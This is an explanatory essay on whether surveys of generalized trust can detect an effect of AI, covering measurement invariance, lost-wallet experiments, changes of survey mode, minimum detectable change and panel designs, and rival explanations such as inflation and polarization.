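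The effect also worked in reverse, as people who had first considered human recruiters worried less about AI, according to the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*. Stoeckel attributes this to people using each decision-maker as a standard for judging the other. If AI becomes a familiar alternative to officials, people may grow more critical of officials whose conduct hasn't changed.

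The same pattern would also appear if people thought AI more likely to discriminate and then tried to keep their second answer fairly close to their first. The study measured expected discrimination in hiring, which is only one part of trust in public institutions. Under either explanation, the result confirms that questions about AI can change answers to later questions.

### Why trust in AI cannot stand in for trust in society

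Polls about AI are plentiful, but recent American figures show that it would be misleading to read a fall in trust in AI as a fall in trust generally. The table compares opinions of AI from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) with Gallup's average confidence rating for 14 institutions.

| Share of American adults | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 39% |
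| Average confidence in 14 institutions | 26% | 28% | 27% |

Opinion of AI improved by nine points and then lost nearly all of the gain, while average confidence in institutions varied by no more than two points. Pew found that trust in the federal government was also nearly flat over the first part of this period, at 16% in June 2023 and 17% in September 2025. Anyone who used the AI poll to measure public trust would have reported a recovery followed by a sharp fall.

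The two kinds of trust also vary differently with age. Across the OECD, the share of people who were confident of none of the six outcomes rises from 24% among those under 30 to 41% among those aged 50 and over. Trust in the national government is only slightly higher among older people. A country with an ageing population could therefore become more sceptical of government AI without trusting its government any less.

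Polls about AI don't always agree. In the United States, young adults have recently become more critical of AI than older adults. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, 47% now think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025, and the share who trust businesses to use it responsibly fell from 30% to 20% over the same period. A young person can think AI might help a tax office and still dislike what companies are doing with it, so survey questions about "trust in AI" need to be worded as carefully as questions about trust in people.

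Trust in AI and trust in people may move in opposite directions. In Stoeckel's experiment, people worried less about AI after thinking about biased human recruiters. If more people came to prefer an algorithm because they had lost faith in officials, a poll would show rising trust in AI while trust in people was falling. A patient may also refuse an AI diagnosis because she has great confidence in her doctor.

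Confidence in large technology companies is harder to classify because they are both institutions and makers of AI. In the Gallup poll of June 2026, 20% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in them, down from 32% in 2020. The share with very little or none rose from 32% to 41% in the last year. Gallup leaves these companies out of its 14-institution average. AI may well have contributed to the recent drop, but confidence was already falling before chatbots became popular, and these companies also run social networks, online shops and advertising businesses. A survey could distinguish these influences by asking separately about companies that mainly make AI and companies that mainly do something else.

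## Comparing trust between countries and between years

A survey result can show an effect of AI only when compared with a result from another year or country. In a survey of 25 countries, Pew Research Center found that 83% of adults in Sweden said most people can be trusted, compared with 55% in the United States and 14% in Turkey. Some of these differences may come from how people in each country understand and answer the question rather than from how much they trust others.

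### Measurement invariance

Nobody can observe trust directly, so researchers model each answer as the result of trust and other influences:

answer = intercept + loading × true trust + error

The loading is how much the answer changes when true trust rises by one point. The intercept is whatever raises or lowers everyone's answers regardless of how trusting they are, such as a translation that makes caution sound rude. The error covers moods, slips and other influences that differ from person to person and average out to zero.

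Suppose average true trust is 5 in both country A and country B, and the survey question has a loading of 0.8 in both. The intercept is 1.0 in A but 1.5 in B, because the translation of "you can't be too careful" used in B sounds unfriendly and people avoid choosing it. The average answer is 1.0 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.0 in A and 1.5 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.5 in B. Country B looks half a point more trusting solely because of the translation.

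Measurement invariance is the condition that a question relates to the underlying attitude in the same way in every group or year compared. Zavala-Rojas, Keles and Schwarz (2026), in *Measurement Invariance of Survey Data across Face-to-face and Video Interview Modes*, distinguish three levels, each stricter than the one before:

- Configural invariance means that the same questions reflect the same attitude in every group.
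- Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal. Researchers can then compare relationships between groups, such as how strongly education goes with trust.
- Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal too. Only then can researchers safely compare average answers.

Testing for invariance requires several questions about the same attitude. With only one question, researchers cannot distinguish a high intercept from high trust, so comparing countries on the standard trust question alone requires assuming that the intercepts are equal. The European Social Survey has three questions, each with a scale from 0 to 10. One is the standard trust question, and the others are about whether most people would try to take advantage of you or be fair, and whether people mostly try to be helpful or look out for themselves. Three questions are just enough to fit the model but too few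 to test configural invariance, so Zavala-Rojas and colleagues assume it.

*Cross-cultural measurement equivalence of generalized trust* (Reeskens and Hooghe, 2008) tested these questions on the European surveys of 2002 and 2004 and found metric but not scalar invariance. The question about helpfulness had the most problems, including major ones in several countries. The results support using the survey to study what correlates with trust across Europe, but not to rank countries by their average scores.

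Differences in measurement can't easily account for large gaps between countries. In the 2021–22 round, people interviewed in person gave an average answer of 6.93 to the standard question in Finland and 4.96 in Italy, according to Zavala-Rojas and colleagues. A half-point difference in the intercept, as in the example, would leave most of that gap unexplained. But it could easily reverse the order of Iceland (6.53) and the Netherlands (6.50).

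These tests check whether the three questions have the same relation to one another in every country, so they would miss a bias that shifted the answers to all three by about the same amount. If politeness raised all three similarly in one country, the result would look just like higher trust.

### The radius of trust

Even with a perfect translation, "most people" may bring different people to mind in different countries. The radius of trust is how wide a circle respondents have in mind when they answer. *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* (Delhey, Newton and Welzel, 2011) estimated it for 51 countries using data from the World Values Survey, which had added separate questions about trust in in-groups and out-groups. A country's radius is wide if the people who say that most people can be trusted are mainly those who trust out-groups, and narrow if they are mainly those who trust their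 own circle.

In 41 of the 51 countries, "most people" referred mainly to out-groups, so the standard question largely measured generalized trust there. The radius of trust was wider in rich countries and much narrower in countries with a Confucian tradition. Some countries' rankings changed greatly when Delhey and colleagues adjusted the trust scores for the radius.

The adjustment lowers the scores of countries where people say they trust "most people" but mean people they know. *Survey* (Huggins, 2011), a news report on the study, quotes Welzel as saying that South Koreans have an especially narrow radius of trust, followed by Thais and Chinese. China is the most striking case because it usually ranks near the top on the unadjusted question. In the study, people were most trusting in Sweden, Switzerland and Norway, and least trusting in Turkey, Rwanda, and Trinidad and Tobago.

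The adjustment makes comparisons fairer only if the questions about in-groups and out-groups mean the same thing in every country. It also gives each country a single radius, estimated at one time. Repeating the estimate in every wave of the survey would show whether the radius is changing as more of people's contacts move online.

Lin and Gelfand argue more broadly that both the standard question and the usual trust game measure a Western form of trust, which people extend to strangers they know nothing about. In more collectivist societies, people may rely on long-standing relationships that give each side good reason to keep its word. A survey about "most people" would miss this kind of trust and record low trust.

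To support their argument, Lin and Gelfand combined five international datasets, three from surveys and two from experiments. Generalized trust was higher in countries that are culturally closer to the United States, and in those with more education, better institutions and more individualism. Biased measures would produce this pattern, but so would good courts and honest officials if they make strangers safer to deal with. Lin and Gelfand themselves cite an experiment in which people trusted strangers more after experiencing institutions that deterred corruption.

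### Lost wallets

Researchers can check the surveys against what people do when they don't know they are being studied. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019), in *Civic honesty around the globe*, handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. An assistant took each wallet to the counter of a bank, hotel, museum, post office, police station or similar place, said he had found it in the street, and left in a hurry. Each wallet was a transparent card case containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's name and email address. Some also held local money worth $13.45. The researchers recorded whether anyone emailed the owner within 100 days.

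On average, people reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where some wallets held $94.15, the rate rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with $94.15. A group of 299 people predicted that reporting in the United States would fall from 73% to 55% as the money increased. They seem to have overestimated how much self-interest drives other people's behavior.

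The national averages ranged from 14% to 76%. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education site at the University of Texas, lists Switzerland and Norway as the most honest countries and China and Morocco as the least. The experiment measures trustworthiness towards a stranger, so it can show whether people in countries with high stated trust have good reason to trust strangers.

In *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us about Social Capital?*, Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues tested which survey measures predict the wallet results. The table shows how much reporting rates differ between countries one standard deviation apart on each measure.

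| Survey measure | Difference in reporting rate |
|---|---|
| Expecting a stranger to return a lost item | 10.7 points |
| Wanting children to learn tolerance and respect for others | 10.2 points |
| Standard trust question | 9.5 points |
| Moral values that apply to everyone, not just one's own group | 6.8 points |
| Disapproving of bribes, fare-dodging and false benefit claims | 6.4 points |
| Trust, reciprocity and altruism in the Global Preferences Survey | No clear difference |

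The standard trust question predicted the wallet results nearly as well as a question about lost property did. Its correlation with the results was 0.58, so it accounts for about a third of the variation between countries. The Global Preferences Survey's trust question, which is about whether people have only the best intentions, did not predict the results. Tannenbaum and colleagues find this difference unsurprising because the survey's designers chose their question to predict how much people send in a trust game. The difference also fits the Harvard experiment, in which the standard question predicted people's trustworthiness better than it predicted how much they sent.

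The wallet study tested front-desk workers in large cities, while most of the surveys covered whole populations. When Tannenbaum and colleagues limited the World Values Survey data to employed people in large cities, the standard question remained one of the best predictors.

These results support at least rough comparisons of trust levels between countries, but they don't show that trust changes when honesty does. The wallet experiment took place once, between 2013 and 2016, and the main analysis pooled each country's survey answers from as far back as 1981. If a country's stated trust fell by five points next year, we couldn't tell from this evidence whether its people had become less likely to return a wallet.

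### What the Chinese wallets measured

China's low ranking led to a dispute over whether an email was the right sign of honesty. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China and also went back to try to recover the wallets. The team used 500 locations in ten cities, according to NetEase's Chinese news article *中国人诚信度排名垫底?* ("Do Chinese people rank last for honesty?"). Owners received an email in 27.4% of cases, but the researchers recovered 77.8% of the wallets.

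Yang and colleagues concluded that people in collectivist cultures tend to keep a lost wallet safe until the owner returns, whereas people in individualist cultures tend to contact the owner. If so, counting emails understates honesty in China. In the model, the email test would have a lower intercept for China.

The original researchers disputed the evidence for this explanation. Yang and colleagues had reported that people in more collectivist provinces were more likely to keep wallets safe, using the share of farmland planted with rice as one measure of collectivism. But they also adjusted separately for each city. Since each city has only one value for rice farming, these adjustments absorb any effect of rice. Tannenbaum, Marechal and Cohn showed in *Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"* that changing which city served as the baseline could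 turn the estimated effect from significantly positive to significantly negative. They then ran 4,400 versions of the analysis without the city adjustments, and none showed a significant effect of collectivism.

*Reply to Tannenbaum et al* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) argued that a provincial measure was unlikely to match the cities perfectly, and that such a small study could not rule out a real link. In *A bizarre failure in the review process at PNAS* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman thought the first point was wrong. He agreed that the sample was small, but noted that a small study with no significant result can't support the original article's strong claim about culture.

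The recovery rate of nearly 78% doesn't depend on that analysis, and it shows that most Chinese workers who sent no email hadn't stolen the wallet. But it doesn't justify ranking China higher, because nobody went back for the unreported wallets in the other 39 countries, and people anywhere are more likely to hand over a wallet when someone asks for it. Emailing also seems to be a better sign of honesty than handing over the wallet when asked. Tannenbaum, Marechal and Cohn found that the researchers recovered the wallet with everything in it in 88% of cases where the worker had emailed, compared with 64% where the worker had not.

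A simpler explanation is that many Chinese people seldom use email. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China…*, handed in 660 wallets in Beijing and Shanghai with a code that opened the messaging app WeChat. People reported 59.3% of them, compared with 7% of the Chinese wallets without money in the original study. Hung and colleagues warn against comparing these rates directly because they also changed other parts of the design. For example, they left wallets in different kinds of places and added a message to some wallets encouraging the finder to report them. Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues report checks suggesting that email use is unlikely to explain the differences between countries in general, though China could be an exception.

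Even a behavioural test can therefore measure different things in different places, and perhaps at different times. In one of Hung and colleagues' online experiments, participants who suspected a scam were less willing to report a lost wallet. If AI-made fraud made people afraid to email an unknown address, a repeat of the 40-country experiment would record a fall in honesty even if nobody had become more inclined to keep what they found.

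### Levels and changes

Comparing how trust changes in two countries requires less than comparing its level. If a country's intercept and loading stay the same from year to year, the intercept drops out when we subtract one year's average from another's:

change in average answer = loading × change in true trust

In the earlier example, A scored 5.0 and B scored 5.5 although their people were equally trusting. If true trust then falls from 5 to 4 in both, the average answer falls to 4.2 in A and 4.7 in B, a drop of 0.8 in each. The misleading half-point gap remains, but it doesn't affect the estimate of change. Reeskens and Hooghe's finding that intercepts differ between European countries therefore doesn't prevent us from comparing trends, as long as each country's intercept stays the same over time.

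The loadings still affect how large the change appears. If B's loading were 0.4, the same loss of trust would lower its average answer by only 0.4, and B would seem to have lost half as much trust as A.

Percentages need more care, because the intercept cancels out only approximately when a question has two possible answers. Suppose trust follows a bell curve in two countries, and each person says that most people can be trusted if their own trust is above some threshold. In one country 50% of people are above it, and in the other 10%. If everyone's trust fell by a fifth of a standard deviation, these shares would fall to about 42% and 7%. The loss would look more than twice as large in the first country, although it was the same in both. With these assumptions, an equal loss would lower Sweden's 83% to about 77% and Turkey's 14% to about 10%.

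All of this assumes that the question means the same thing every year, and AI may break that condition. When the intercept can move, the equation becomes:

change in average answer = change in intercept + loading × change in true trust

Warnings about cloned voices could make people more careful without lowering their opinion of others, or people could start to count anonymous online accounts among "most people". If either change lowered A's intercept from 1.0 to 0.6, its average answer would fall from 5.0 to 4.6 with no change in true trust. A half-point fall in true trust with the intercept still at 1.0 would produce the same average.

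Comparing A with a country that uses less AI wouldn't solve this. If the meaning of the question changes most where AI is most common, the heaviest users of AI will show the largest falls in measured trust, even if trust itself hasn't changed.

Testing for invariance between years would detect some of these changes. Only one of the three European questions mentions being careful. If scam warnings lowered the answers to that question but not to the ones about fairness and helpfulness, the test would detect the change. But if people began to picture online accounts when answering all three, the answers could fall together and the test could miss it.

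### Changes of survey mode

Survey organizations can also shift the intercept by changing the survey mode, which is whether people answer face to face, by phone, on paper or on the web. People tend to give more socially acceptable answers when an interviewer is close by. People answering on a screen may be distracted, and they see a fixed list of answers. The General Social Survey's experiment showed that displaying "it depends" on that list can greatly reduce the share who choose trust.

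The General Social Survey changed how it collects answers just before generative AI spread. According to NORC's *What's New in 2024*, the survey used face-to-face interviews from 1972 to 2018, a web questionnaire in 2021 because of the pandemic, and a mixture of face-to-face, web and phone in 2022 and 2024. NORC recommends that anyone reporting the recent figures warn that differences from earlier years may come from the new methods as well as from real changes in opinion.

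This warning applies to the record low in trust. The large fall between 2018 and 2022 spans the change in survey mode, so part of it may be an artefact. The further fall of 1.2 points by 2024 is easier to interpret because NORC repeated the 2022 design.

The share of people who answer in each mode can change even when the survey design stays the same. Suppose 33% of people give the trusting answer face to face, but only 25% of the same kind of people do so on the web. If 60% of respondents use the web, the overall result will be 28.2%. If 75% use it two years later, the result will be 27%. This hypothetical drop of 1.2 points is as large as the real one between 2022 and 2024.

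One remedy is to compare face-to-face answers only with other face-to-face answers. However, the people who choose each survey mode differ, so each group must be weighted to resemble the population. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* provides such weights for 2022 and 2024 and tests them on 143 questions about attitudes. On 70% of the questions, results from face-to-face and phone interviews were closer to those of 2016–2018 than the web results were. The pattern persisted after adjusting for demographic differences.

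This is good evidence that the change of mode affected many of the survey's trends. It doesn't show that the interviews gave the more accurate answers, since opinions may have changed after 2018 and the web answers may be more candid. The weights can't correct for differences they don't include. For example, if wary people prefer filling in a web form to letting an interviewer into their home, the web group will be less trusting even when its age, sex and education match the population's. NORC advises against analysing a single mode.

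NORC's own experiment allows a cleaner comparison. In 2022 and 2024, NORC randomly chose whether to offer each person the web questionnaire or a face-to-face interview first. Researchers can compare trust between these two groups, regardless of which format people eventually used. Any difference beyond chance must come from which format was offered first, either because this changed people's answers or because it changed who took part.

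During the pandemic, the European Social Survey also let people in six countries choose a live video interview instead of one in person, and Zavala-Rojas and colleagues tested whether the answers were comparable. For the three trust questions, they found metric invariance in all six countries. Scalar invariance was full in Finland, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway, partial in Estonia, and absent in Iceland. They also cite an earlier Dutch study by Revilla that found scalar invariance between in-person interviews and web questionnaires. A change of mode may thus affect answers to the trust questions less than answers to most others, perhaps because people feel less pressure to give a particular answer about trust than about, say, immigration.

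The effect of a new interview mode on a national average depends on how many people switch to it. In Estonia, people interviewed by video averaged 6.10 on the standard question, and people interviewed in person averaged 5.70. The video group was also 14 years younger on average and about twice as likely to have a university education, so the gap of 0.4 may reflect who chose video more than how video affects answers. Even if the mode caused the entire gap, it would raise the national average by only about 0.06, because fewer than one in six Estonians chose video. With the same effect, the average would have risen by 0.4 if everyone had switched.

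## How large a change must be, and how long it takes to show

Even if a question kept the same meaning and survey mode for decades, its results would vary a little by chance, because each survey reaches a different sample of people. A real change in trust has to be large enough to stand out from this variation. Surveys of the usual size can miss changes of several percentage points.

### The minimum detectable change

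Suppose a survey puts the standard trust question to *n* randomly chosen people, and a share *p* of them say that most people can be trusted. The standard error measures how far such a result typically falls from the true figure by chance:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The margin of error that pollsters publish is 1.96 standard errors. When we compare two surveys, both contribute chance error:

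standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

If the surveys are equally precise, this is about 1.41 times the standard error of either one.

Researchers usually call a change statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors of the difference, because chance alone would produce so large a difference only 5% of the time. But if the true change were exactly that large, the observed change would fall short of the threshold half the time. To have an 80% chance of finding a change (80% "power"), the true change must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, since 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. This gives:

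minimum detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error of the difference = 2.8 × standard error of the difference

The World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* uses the same multiplier to plan experiments. For two equally precise polls, the minimum detectable change is about twice the published margin of error (2.8 × 1.41 ÷ 1.96 = 2.02).

Pew Research Center gives a margin of error of ±1.4 points for the 9,482 members of its American panel who answered in March 2025. The standard error is therefore 0.71 points for one survey and 1.01 points for the difference between two such surveys, which makes the minimum detectable change 2.8 points.

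The General Social Survey (GSS) splits its sample between several versions of the trust question, so each version gets fewer responses. One version with the standard two answer options received 588 responses in 2022 and 630 in 2024, according to the GSS codebook. With 600 responses per wave and about a third of people trusting, the minimum detectable change is 7.6 percentage points.

That figure ignores weighting, which reduces precision. A simple random sample of 9,482 people would have a margin of ±1.0 points, but Pew's margin was ±1.4, about what a simple random sample half that size would give. If weighting reduced the GSS's precision as much, its minimum detectable change would be about 10.6 points, nearly as large as the 12-point fall in American trust between 1972 and 2018.

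### What a survey can miss

An observed change smaller than the minimum can still be statistically significant. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains that it needs to be only about 70% as large as the minimum, which is about 2 points for two Pew surveys. The minimum is how large a true change must be for a survey to find it reliably.

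Significant results from small surveys are also likely to be exaggerated. Skeptric's *Statistical Testing*, a blog post that draws on a paper by Andrew Gelman and John Carlin, warns that they can greatly overstate an effect or even get its direction wrong. Suppose trust truly fell by 1 point between two GSS waves with 600 answers each. The observed change would be significant only if it exceeded 5.3 points, over five times the true change. A change that large would appear about 7% of the time, and in about one in seven of those cases it would show trust rising.

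Trust may have changed even when the measured change is not significant. In the GSS version above, the unweighted share of trusting answers rose from 33.5% in 2022 to 34.4% in 2024. Given the chance error, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 6.

The overall GSS figure, which combines all versions of the question, fell by about one point to a record low between 2022 and 2024. Combining the versions gives more precision, but the drop may still be chance. Even if all 3,544 people in the 2022 sample and all 3,309 in the 2024 sample had answered the same question, the minimum detectable change would have been 2.9 points.

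Results for single countries in international surveys need the same caution. Transparency International New Zealand's *Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions* reports that the OECD surveyed 2,004 New Zealanders in 2025 and that trust in local government had risen by more than two points since 2021. With two random samples of that size, the minimum detectable change is about 4.4 points, so a rise of just over two could easily be chance.

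An average across countries is more precise. If 29 countries each had samples as large as New Zealand's, the minimum detectable change in their average would be about 0.8 points. This makes international averages useful for studying AI, which is spreading in many countries at once. But an effect confined to a few countries would not show up in the average, and changes of government or economic shocks can still move it by more than sampling error.

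### How many years a change takes

American trust fell by 12 points from 1972 to 2018, or about 0.26 points a year. At that pace, two Pew surveys would have to be about 11 years apart to detect the change reliably (2.8 ÷ 0.26), and two GSS waves with 600 answers each about 29 years apart (7.6 ÷ 0.26).

Trust can change faster than it has in the United States. Silver and colleagues cite World Values Survey results showing that trust rose by around 10 points or more over two decades in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. That is around half a point or more a year, about twice the American pace.

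The table shows how many years it would take to detect different rates of change if researchers repeated each survey with the same precision. The surveys include Pew's very large 2023–24 Religious Landscape Study and a February 2026 survey about AI, for which Pew Research Center (2026) reports a margin of error of ±1.6 points.

| Survey | People | Minimum detectable change | Years at 0.26 points a year | Years at 0.5 | Years at 1 |
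|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2023–24 | 36,908 | 1.6 points | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Pew, March 2025 | 9,482 | 2.8 points | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Pew, February 2026 | 5,119 | 3.2 points | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| GSS, one version | About 600 | 7.6 points | 29 | 15 | 8 |

In this version, trust would have to move by 3.8 points a year, almost 15 times the historical pace, for a change to be detectable between one GSS wave and the next, two years later. A sudden collapse would show quickly, but a slow effect of AI could go unnoticed for a decade or more.

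Researchers can shorten the wait by using every wave instead of only the first and last. If Pew asked the question every year with a margin of ±1.4 and fitted a straight line through the results, it could reliably detect the historical pace in eight years instead of 11. The same method would cut the wait for the GSS version from 29 years to about 20. This works best if the change is steady, because a straight line would not accurately describe ten flat years and one sudden drop.

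### Effects on part of the population

The national figure also understates what happens to the people whom AI affects. If AI lowers trust by 5 points among half of the population and has no effect on the rest, the national figure falls by only 2.5 points:

national change = share affected × change among those affected

Two Pew surveys would have about a 70% chance of detecting a fall of 2.5 points, and two GSS waves with 600 answers each would have about a 15% chance. If AI affected only a tenth of the population, trust within that group would have to fall by 28 points to lower the national figure by 2.8 points, Pew's minimum detectable change.

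The diluted fall is half the size of a 5-point fall across the whole population, and detecting a change half as large with the same reliability takes a survey of four times as many people.

Identifying the affected half and examining it separately is cheaper. This halves the sample and raises Pew's minimum detectable change to 4 points, but the change within that half is 5 points, compared with 2.5 across the whole sample, so the chance of detecting it rises from about 70% to 94%. Researchers would need to know whom AI affects. They would also need to choose the group in advance, because anyone who searches through enough groups will find a large change somewhere by chance.

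### Following the same people

A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, can detect smaller changes than separate surveys of the same size. If a panel happens to include unusually trusting people, it includes them both times, so much of that chance error cancels out when we subtract one result from the other.

Pew asked 4,451 members of its panel whether most people can be trusted, in March 2020 and again in February 2025. Of these, 73% gave the same answer both times, 14% changed to the trusting answer and 11% changed away from it. The other 2% didn't answer in at least one of the surveys.

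If each person who gained trust counts as +1, each who lost it as −1 and everyone else as 0, the average is a net gain of 3 points, with a standard error of √((0.14 + 0.11 − 0.03²)/4,451), or 0.75 points. For the change between two separate samples of 4,451 people, with 55% trusting (the share Pew found in February 2025 when the other answer was "cannot be trusted"), the standard error would be 1.05 points. Using a panel therefore lowers the minimum detectable change from about 3.0 points to 2.1, ignoring weighting in both cases. Separate surveys would need about 8,800 people each to match the panel's precision.

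Following the same people helps because their answers are stable. If their answers in 2025 had been unrelated to their answers in 2020, about half would have changed, and there would have been no advantage.

A panel can also reveal changes that cancel out in the national figure. If AI made 5% of people more trusting and another 5% less trusting, surveys that question different people each time would show no change, but a panel might show more people switching their answers than usual. Some people switch only because they answer carelessly or are unsure, so researchers would need to know the normal rate of switching.

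It also helps to have information about people from before their answers change. Of the 4,451 people, 2,751 had told Pew about their finances in September 2019, and those who didn't live comfortably were more likely to lose trust afterwards. If a panel recorded people's use of AI now, researchers could later compare it with changes in their trust.

The net gain of 3 points is evidence against a large loss of trust among these people while generative AI was spreading. But the first survey began about a week after the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic, which may have made the starting point unusual. People who lost trust may also have left the panel. Only about 3% of the people Pew tried to recruit answered its March 2025 survey, and the margin of error doesn't include errors from differences between them and the other 97% that weighting can't correct.

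A panel also leaves out everyone who has reached adulthood since it began, unless its organizers add new members. It can therefore miss a decline that comes from less trusting generations replacing more trusting ones.

Other surveys have followed the same people over time. NORC's *Guidelines for Paid Supplements to the GSS 2026* describes a GSS panel that ran from 2006 to 2014, and another that returned in 2020–21 to people first interviewed in 2016 and 2018. Mark Boukes's *World Value Survey* describes a panel within the Dutch part of the survey, with waves in 2012, 2020 and 2026. The first two waves could show how much people's trust usually changed before generative AI, though the gaps between waves are unequal.

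### From exposure to changed attitudes

Someone scammed with a cloned voice might become warier of strangers the same day. But if adults mostly keep the trust they learned as children, as Uslaner thinks, AI's main effect on trust would appear as new generations grow up.

Suppose, for illustration, that adult life lasts about 60 years, so new adults replace about a sixtieth of the adult population each year. If AI left every new adult 10 points less trusting than they would otherwise have been, and changed nobody else, it would lower national trust by only 0.17 points a year. Detecting that change reliably would require two Pew surveys 17 years apart, or two GSS waves with 600 answers each, 46 years apart.

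Researchers could detect the effect sooner by looking only at young adults. In this example, people aged 18 to 29 make up a fifth of adults, and the new generation would replace all of them within 12 years, lowering the group's trust by 0.83 points a year. With a fifth of Pew's sample, the minimum detectable change is 6.3 points, so the effect would become detectable in about eight years instead of 17. Since recent generations were already less trusting than earlier ones, researchers would then have to check whether the decline had become steeper.

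Generational replacement can explain the usual pace of change in trust in the United States. Silver and colleagues report that 44% of Americans aged 65 and over say most people can be trusted, compared with 26% of those aged 18 to 29. If people kept these views for life, replacing a sixtieth of adults each year, old with young, would lower trust by about 0.3 percentage points a year, close to the actual decline of 0.26. This calculation is rough because people may become more trusting as they age.

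There is also a limit to how fast generational replacement can lower trust. Even if no new adult trusted anyone, replacing a group that was 44% trusting would lower the national figure by only about 0.7 points a year. A faster fall, if it were real, would mean that adults were changing their minds. This seems possible, since 25% of Pew's panel gave a different answer after five years, though some of them probably answered carelessly.

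### From one wave to the next

A survey can't show a change until its next wave, and the main ones run every two years or less often. NORC conducts the General Social Survey (GSS) in even-numbered years and has opened the 2026 wave to respondents.

Each wave also takes time. NORC planned about 33 weeks of data collection for 2024 and had taken longer in 2022, according to *Graphical Tools for Monitoring GSS Data Collection Progress* (Seeskin, O'Dell and Smylie, 2026). If a scandal over AI fraud broke halfway through a wave, the published result would mix answers from before and after it. Interview dates would help separate them, but people who respond early may differ from those who need several reminders.

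The problem is greater in the World Values Survey, where countries take part years apart. According to the European Values Study, a partner survey, the 2017–2022 wave eventually included data collected in India in 2023. Most countries in that wave answered before ChatGPT appeared, and India after. In the current wave (2024–2026), Canada and Thailand went first (World Values Survey, 2025), and researchers planned the British survey for 2026 (Policy Institute at King's, *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*). AI changed a great deal in between, so researchers should compare countries by interview date and not only by wave.

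The European Social Survey, which also runs every two years, is phasing out face-to-face interviews. Its *ESS Round 12 Survey Specification* (2024) required larger countries to collect at least 800 effective interviews face to face and another 800 on the web or on paper. An effective interview is worth as much as one from a simple random sample, so countries usually need more actual interviews than effective ones. The British target was 2,226 (UKRI, *European Social Survey Round 12 Data collection update January 2026*, 2026). The next round, in 2027/28, will have no face-to-face interviews (European Social Survey, *Round 12 Survey Specification published*).

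Splitting the sample lets researchers estimate the effect of the new mode and correct for it, but the correction adds chance error. Suppose Round 11 (2023/24) and Round 13 (2027/28) each have 1,600 effective interviews in a country. The minimum detectable change between them would be about 0.10 standard deviations if the mode stayed the same, and about 0.17 with the correction. On a question that half of people answer each way, trust would have to change by nearly 9 percentage points, instead of 5, to be detected. Researchers could reduce the added error by pooling countries, provided the change of mode has much the same effect in each.

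### From fieldwork to publication

Pew published its March 2025 survey in early May, less than two months after the last interview. Large academic surveys take longer. NORC collected the 2024 GSS between April and December and had just released the data when its *America's Social Mirror* (2025) appeared in June 2025. NORC then released more of the data in stages. The third release in its combined file is dated March 2026.

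The full results of an international survey also depend on when the last country's data is ready. The European Social Survey's *ESS Data Portal* released the first Round 11 data, from 13 countries, in June 2024. The complete data from 31 countries came out in November 2025, according to the University of Latvia's *European Social Survey Round 11 Data Now Available* (2025). An average calculated from the early data can therefore change as countries are added, even though nobody's answer has changed. The World Values Survey gives the researchers who run it in each country access to new data before the public release, so they could be the first to see an effect.

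The table gives the schedules of the main surveys, including the European Values Study's *Survey 2026*, which shares data collection in Europe with the World Values Survey.

| Survey | How often | Current or latest fieldwork | Time to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | Every two years | 2026 | 2024 data came out by June 2025 |
| Pew's trust questions | Irregular | February and March 2025 | Results came out in May 2025 |
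| European Social Survey | Every two years | September 2025 to May 2026 | Complete 2023/24 data came out in November 2025 |
| World Values Survey | Waves starting in 2017 and 2024 | 2024 to 2026 | Final update for 2017–2022 came out in April 2024 |
| European Values Study | Waves in 2017 and 2026 | December 2025 and through 2026 | Varies by country |
| OECD Trust Survey | Every two years | September to November 2025 in New Zealand | Report came out in June 2026 |

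Suppose a surge of AI fraud in January 2027 immediately lowered national trust by 5 points. Pew could ask about trust within weeks and publish the answer that spring. The next GSS wave would be in 2028 and, if the release followed the 2024 schedule, the data would appear in mid-2029, two and a half years after the drop. Even then, comparing two waves of the version with 600 answers would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting the drop.

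## Whether a change in trust can be attributed to AI

Suppose a survey finds a fall in trust that is too large to be chance, and neither the question nor the survey mode has changed. The case for blaming AI would then run as follows:

1. Trust fell.
2. AI spread over the same period.
3. Nothing else explains the fall.
4. Therefore AI caused it.

Surveys can establish the first two premises. The third is much harder to defend because much else has happened since ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

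### Rival explanations

Inflation may have lowered trust. In 2022 it was the highest in decades in the United States and much of Europe, and prices stayed high after it slowed. People who are short of money have more to lose from a dishonest stranger, and they may also blame the government. In Pew's panel, people who did not live comfortably in 2019 were more likely to lose trust by 2025, which fits this explanation. Inflation and chatbots reached most rich countries within a year or two of each other, so the timing of a fall in trust is weak evidence of which one caused it.

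The pandemic could affect surveys for many years. Someone who was 12 in 2020 turned 18 in 2026, after a disrupted adolescence and with chatbots as a normal part of school. If AI makes new generations less trusting, the effect should appear first among young adults. But for the next several years, young adults will also be people whose schooling the pandemic interrupted.

Political polarization and social media are connected, and both long predate generative AI. Melnikov (2023), in *Mobile Internet and Political Polarization*, used Gallup polls of about 1.77 million Americans from 2008 to 2017 to study the arrival of 3G, the first mobile network that let people browse the web freely on their phones. After gaining access, Democrats became more liberal and Republicans became more conservative. People who come to see half the country as dishonest may well answer a survey question about trust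 by saying that "you can't be too careful."

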